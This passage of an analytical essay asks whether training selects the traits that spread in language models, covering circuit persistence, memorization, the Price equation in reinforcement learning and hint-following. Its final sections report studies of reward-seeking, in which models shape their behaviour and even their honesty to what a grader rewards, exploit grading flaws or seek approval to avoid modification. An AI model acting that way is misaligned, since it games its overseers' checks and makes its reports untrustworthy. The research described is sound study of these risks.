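The early circuits may not have been mechanisms for doing the tasks, since the model's accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tests was close to chance for most of the main phase. The shared components may instead do work that almost any prompt requires. In five other models that had finished training, Li and Subramani found that removing the circuit for one task hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on that task.

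The final phase added little more than 1% to the amount of training, but scores rose sharply.

| Task | Before the final phase | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2% | 37% |
| Easy science questions | 27% | 60% |
| Copying a color given in the prompt | 38% | 98% |

Circuit reuse also changed, rising to 30–33% on the color task and falling to 7% on the name test. The name test also provides the clearest case of a role that did not last. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main phase, removing a larger version of its circuit lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random components, by 50 to 70% of the model's original accuracy. After the final phase, the difference was only 9 to 13%. A forecast that the circuit would remain this important would have been correct for almost 4 trillion tokens before failing within the next 51 billion.

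The difference could have shrunk because the model stopped using the circuit or because random removals became more harmful. OLMo-2-1B is small enough that removing a handful of random components can lower its accuracy a lot. We also cannot tell what caused the change, because the data and the learning rate changed together. Li and Subramani think the scores probably jumped because the curated text contains more material like the tests.

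### What further training overwrites

Some of what a model has learned lasts only if training keeps reinforcing it, even when the data doesn't change. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied passages that Pythia models have memorized, meaning that a model given the first 32 tokens produces the next 32 without an error. They compared memorized passages that appear more than five times in the training data with those that appear at most five times.

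To see how further training affects a passage, they split the change in its loss into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the loss on the passage changes when the weights change. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would most improve the model's prediction of the passage. An update with positive alignment reinforces the memory, one with negative alignment erodes it, and one with zero alignment changes the weights without affecting that prediction.

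From about step 256 onward in Pythia 1B, updates from other training text were increasingly negatively aligned with the often-repeated passages. These updates were therefore continually overwriting the model's memories of those passages, and the repetitions restored them. For the rare memorized passages, alignment stayed near zero for most of training, so the model kept them with little or no repetition.

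Suppose, for example, that other text raises the loss on a repeated passage by 0.02 every 1,000 steps, and that each new occurrence lowers it by 0.4. The passage must then recur about every 20,000 steps to keep its loss from rising overall. If its copies disappear from the data, its loss will rise by 2 over the next 100,000 steps. Other text would not raise the loss on a rare passage with an alignment of zero.

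The model keeps the repeated passages because training continues to reward them, which fits the maintenance claim. The rare passages are closer to the useful traits Schwartz described, which can remain in a population without recent selection for their usefulness. The model recites both kinds equally well at the last checkpoint, but training on new data would affect them very differently.

Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each available checkpoint rather than tracing the actual updates. They had to estimate part of the optimizer's state, and they studied only 32 passages of each kind per model. The erosion was weaker in larger models, which fits earlier findings that larger models forget less. How long a memory lasts may therefore depend on model size as well as on the data.

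### How much permanence a claim about selection needs

Defenders of adaptationist explanations can reply that they never claimed the structures would last. Biologists who say that selection favored distinctive egg markings mean that it did so where other birds lay eggs in the nest, so the loss of these markings on islands without those birds is not evidence against the claim. A claim about a network can likewise be limited to the data and settings under which the structure formed.

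Most claims also require a structure to survive much less than unlimited training. Prakash and Martin trained their digit network on 1,000 images in batches of 200, so it went through the full set 2 million times in 10 million steps. Language models typically see most of their text only a few times. If nobody trains a model further, its structures will last as long as its weights do.

I think this reply succeeds for claims about origin and maintenance, and for modest claims about persistence. The networks that kept using ridge regression for 150,000 steps support a claim about that period, even if they would have stopped using it later. But people who limit a claim to certain conditions have to name them in advance. Otherwise they can dismiss any reversal by saying that the conditions were different. The limits also matter in practice, because developers often train a finished model further,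 as OLMo's did when they moved to curated text.

### Wording a persistence claim and testing it

The claim that an induction head will stay because training selected it is too vague to test. A testable version would be: "If training continues from this checkpoint for 100,000 steps on the same mixture of text, with a constant learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the model will still correctly continue at least 90% of repeated random sequences, and disabling this head will still halve that score." This version covers both the behavior and the head because either could last without the other.

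To test the claim, a researcher would load the weights and the optimizer's running averages, then continue training several copies, each with the text in a different order. The claim fails if either measure drops below its stated level in most copies.

The result of the test can depend on the learning rate. At 0.001, the weight decay in this claim removes almost all of an unsupported weight within 100,000 steps. At 0.00001, which a run might reach near its end, 90% of the weight remains after the same number of steps, so a structure could pass the test even if nothing in the training data supported it. Suddenly raising the rate at the last checkpoint can disturb the network, so it would be better to start from a checkpoint saved before the rate began to fall.

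For a model like OLMo-2-1B, four training runs continued from the end of the main phase would separate the effects of data and learning rate. Two runs would use the original text and two the curated text. In each pair, one run would keep the learning rate constant and the other would lower it. If the circuit for the name test lost its importance only on the curated text, the claim that it persists on the original text would still hold. If it also lost importance on the original text when the learning rate fell, the new data could not be the whole cause.

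## Whether reinforcement learning selects every trait that it spreads

After pretraining, a language model's first training on text, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs such as correct answers to math problems. Other traits often become more common at the same time, including some that the reward rule does not cover. Their spread does not by itself show that training selected them. It is easier to assume selection here than in pretraining because reinforcement learning works more like natural selection.

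### A population of outputs

Pretraining makes the next word in the training text more likely, whereas reinforcement learning acts on a population of the model's own outputs. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each output with others for the same prompt. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question and two are right. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the right answers an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The update then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, just as selection cannot change a population whose members all do equally well.

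*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how an output's probability π changes during reinforcement learning. Apart from noise, each update changes π by η × π × f, where η is the learning rate and f measures success. Biologists use a similar formula, the replicator equation, for populations in which each type grows according to how common it is and how well it does. One fox's success does not give a similar fox more cubs, but in a language model, f also depends on the success of other outputs, including answers to other prompts. All outputs come from the same weights, so reinforcing one changes the probability of the rest.

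### The Price equation

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats each pair of a prompt and an output as a member of a population. Each pair has a trait score s. For a yes-or-no trait, s is 1 if the output has the trait and 0 otherwise. The trait level T is the probability-weighted average score, E[s], and ω is a pair's probability after an update divided by its probability before.

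Let s′ be a pair's score after the update. Multiplying by ω converts the old probabilities into the new ones, so the new trait level is E[ωs′] and the change is

ΔT = E[ωs′] − E[s]

Writing s′ as s + Δs gives

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]

Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the update, so the average of ω is 1. The first two terms therefore equal E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is the covariance of ω and s:

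ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe evolving populations. The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when outputs with more of the trait become more likely. The other term, transmission, measures changes in the trait score of the same output. It is zero for any trait that can be read from the text, since the same answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. It can be nonzero for a trait inside the network, because an update can change how the network represents the same text.

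Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward rule does not explicitly target it but the selection term makes it more or less common.

### A rise and fall under one reward rule

In an invented example, 40% of a model's answers to math problems use bullet points. Early in training, most bulleted answers show their working and are right more often than the others. Over one stretch of training, bulleted answers become 1.10 times as likely. Later, nearly all answers show their working, and the bulleted ones stand out mainly for skipping steps. Over a second stretch, they become 0.95 times as likely.

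| Stretch of training | Share with bullets before | Change in their probability | Selection term | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | × 1.10 | +4.0 points | 44% |
| Later | 44% | × 0.95 | −2.2 points | 41.8% |

The early selection term is 0.40 × 1.10 − 0.40 × 1, or 0.04. The transmission term is zero throughout, because whether a given answer has bullets never changes.

The trend reversed because the correlation between bullets and success changed, even though the reward rule checked only the final number throughout. Complete knowledge of that rule would not have been enough to predict that the share would fall after climbing to 44%.

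A trait that the reward rule does target should behave more predictably. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training in which the program that checks answers makes mistakes. If the program accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the model's share of wrong answers falls steadily and never rises. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would slow the decline but not reverse it.

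### Learning to follow hints

Soubki and colleagues began with a simulation small enough that they could calculate every quantity exactly. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Each answer had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward. Some answers also had a trait. The researchers varied the correlation between the trait and quality, then trained each version for 2,000 updates. Rewards followed the same course in every version, but the trait spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones.

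They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four possible answers. Each prompt included a hint, for example that another person had suggested D. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right across versions of the experiment. Each version had three runs of 100 updates. Each update used 16 new questions, and the model answered each one eight times.

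To measure how far the model followed hints, the researchers gave it 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. They counted how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose that option when the hint suggested another. The result is 0 if hints make no difference and 1 if the model always copies them.

| Hints correct during training | Effect of wrong hints at the end |
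|---|---|
| No hints | Near zero |
| 10% | Near zero |
| 25% | Near zero |
| 50% | One run in three followed almost every wrong hint |
| 75% | Two runs in three did |
| 90% | Two runs in three did |

The model trained without hints answered 99% of the hint-free test questions correctly, so it was able to learn the task. Each question had four options, so a hint that was right 25% of the time was no better than a guess. The model learned to depend on hints only in versions where they were right more often than that. Even then, the outcome varied between runs with the same hint accuracy.

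At the end of training, the selection terms added up to within 0.016 of the measured change in hint-following, averaged over the runs in each version. But hint-following is a doubtful example of a trait that merely accompanied success. If hints are right 90% of the time, copying them earns the reward 90% of the time by producing the right answer. Training therefore probably selected for copying hints, although the reward rule did not include them, and following *wrong* hints was the by-product. The definition of a hitchhiker depends on what the reward rule includes, whereas Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for depends on what causes success.

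### Features inside the model

To study traits inside a model, Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of features. They chose 15 features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base: five that were more active in correct answers to school math problems, five that were less active, and five whose activity had almost no correlation with correctness. They then trained the model on such problems for 20 updates. They changed only the layers after the one they measured, so the transmission term was zero.

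Features that were initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Both trends leveled off after three to five updates, although the model kept getting better at the problems. The share of correct answers in training rose from 16% over the first three batches to 63% over the last three.

When training could change every layer, the average activity of feature 27505 fell, even though the feature was more active in correct answers and those answers became more likely. Over the first three updates of one run, selection raised the average by 0.097, while transmission lowered it by 0.143 because the same text now activated the feature less. The two other runs showed the same pattern. Training favored outputs with the feature, but someone who looked only at the average would have concluded the opposite.

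None of these experiments produced the reversal in the bullet-point example. Soubki and colleagues report temporary changes in some features that had no initial correlation with success, but no trait that first spread because it correlated with success and then declined because it no longer did. The Price equation allows such a reversal and gives its size once the probabilities are known, but its occurrence in language models under a fixed reward rule remains a prediction.

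Developers also change the objective during this stage of training, which is a more obvious cause of reversal. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that alternating between objectives can produce several outcomes, including what it calls "strategy churn". A reversal with this cause would be evidence about a change in what training rewarded, unlike the reversal in the example.

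Some traits may spread too far to reverse easily. If a model copies every hint, its eight answers to a question are all right or all wrong. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage of zero, and the copying stays even if the hints have become useless. Occasional answers that ignore the hint would restore some variation, but if they were very rare, the model would change slowly. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that some undesirable shortcuts became harder to remove once learned, though a lack of variation may not be the reason. In some cases, a shortcut became more common while the model's ordinary score held steady or improved.

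### Why the selection term does not identify causes

Soubki and colleagues describe the Price equation as an "accounting mechanism". The equation holds for any change in probabilities, so the close match between their estimates and the measured changes shows that their samples were large enough. They also needed the updated model to calculate ω, so they could not have used the method to forecast the next change.

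A positive selection term does not by itself show why a trait spread. If someone changed a model's weights at random, some outputs would become more likely, and any trait more common among those outputs would have a positive selection term. Frank notes that a decomposition like this is "purely a description of change with no explicit causal meaning". A causal reading requires further assumptions about what would happen if one part changed and the rest did not. For instance, Fisher's average effect of a gene can be read as the result of swapping that gene at random while averaging over the other genes in the population.

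The equations in *Rate or Fate?* show how a trait can spread without any advantage in reward. Suppose a model writes correct answers in several styles, which all earn the same reward, and yᵢ is the share of correct answers in style i. When the checker is better than chance, this share changes at a rate proportional to

yᵢ(yᵢ − Σyⱼ²)

A style's share grows only if it is larger than the sum of the squares of all the styles' shares. Common styles have an advantage because the model writes them more often, so training reinforces them more often.

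With three styles at 40%, 35% and 25%, the sum of the squared shares is 0.345, so the first style grows, the second grows very slightly, and the third shrinks. Once the first reaches about 42% and the third falls to about 23%, the sum is 0.353, and the second style, still at about 35%, begins to shrink. A trait found only in the second style would therefore spread among the correct answers and then decline, even though it never affected the reward. The calculation assumes a simplified model in which styles do not influence each other through shared weights, but it shows that a trait's spread can reverse without any change in its correlation with success.

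Chance can matter a lot in real models too. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times with the same prompts in the same order, using the model's own rating of each answer as the reward. The resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one sounded like a party loyalist, and another wrote strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls it a toy project, and a model that sets its own reward is an unusual case, since a small early change can alter the ratings that guide the next change. Still, anyone who argues that one of these personas spread because it was useful would have to explain why it did not spread in the other runs.

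To find out whether a trait causes success, a researcher has to change only that trait. The biologist Malte Andersson did this in 1982 with long-tailed widowbirds. He shortened some males' tails, lengthened others by gluing on feathers, and found that males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. Soubki and colleagues present the long tail as a trait that goes with fitness without causing it, but the experiment suggests that it does cause success, at least in mating. They are thinking of fitness as the number of surviving descendants, for which the result could differ, but mating success is surely a large part of that.

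The bullet points would need two such tests. The first is to remove the bullets from finished answers and score the answers again, which would show whether the checker rewards bullets directly. A checker that scores only the final number cannot reward them directly, but bullets might still help the model reach the right number. The second test is therefore to tell the model at random to write with or without bullets and compare how often it gets the number right. If neither test showed a difference, the bullets would have spread for some other reason.

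The experiment with hints intervenes in another way, by changing the relationship between a trait and success during training. The questions and the reward rule were the same in every version, so the accuracy of the hints must explain why hint-following spread in some versions and not in others, as far as three runs of each can show. This is better evidence about causes than the match between the measured curve and the Price equation. To test for a reversal with the same setup, a researcher could start with hints that are 90% accurate, reduce their accuracy to 10% while the model still ignores some of them, and see whether hint-following declines. A decline would not prove that the model had lost the ability to copy hints, because another mechanism could be masking that ability.

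### Reward-seeking over one training run

Reinforcement learning may spread reward-seeking, a much-discussed trait in which a model bases its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this trait at several checkpoints from one run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

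They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. The first copy's documents implied that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy wrote list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favor would be 40 percentage points. A model that favored list comprehensions regardless of the grader's preference would write them equally often in both cases, so its gap would be zero.

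The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small and changed less, so the model had not just become more responsive to anyone's preferences. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model could finish a task only by using a tool it had promised not to use. The late checkpoint was more honest if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty than if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, but this difference was small at the early checkpoint.

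A gap at a single checkpoint would be hard to interpret, because even an unmodified open model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 33 points on list comprehensions. The gap rose to 86 points in a version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. The trend across the o3 run is more informative because the same test gave different results as training continued.

Evidence that a trait spread during reinforcement learning does not show that training selected the trait for what it does. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether the reward-seeking checkpoints earned more reward because they were seeking it. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that would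 do equally well in training. If so, we cannot infer from high reward which of them training favored.

The trend may also be specific to certain models or training methods. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

### Why varied training might spread reward-seeking

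Suppose a model gets 10,000 updates, divided equally among 10 kinds of task. Then 1,000 updates reinforce a habit that helps with only one kind, while all 10,000 reinforce a strategy that helps with every kind, such as doing whatever the grader rewards. With 1,000 kinds of task, only 10 updates would reinforce each specialized habit, but all 10,000 would still reinforce the general strategy.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. For it to dominate, each tenfold drop in its initial frequency requires multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor.

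In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues offer a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it in several training setups. Like the toy model, the framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favors strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. This prediction goes further than the Price equation because it links the spread of a trait to something developers can change before training starts.

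But other strategies also work across environments, such as doing arithmetic and reading the instructions carefully. If reward-seeking spread faster in more varied training, that would be good evidence that training selects for strategies that work widely, but reward-seeking might be only one of them. A sharper test would use tasks where the grader sometimes rewards something other than what the instructions ask for. Researchers could vary how often this happens while keeping the variety of tasks the same, then measure at each checkpoint how much more often the model follows the grader than the instructions. If training selects for reward-seeking itself, this gap should grow faster when following the grader earns more reward than following the instructions.
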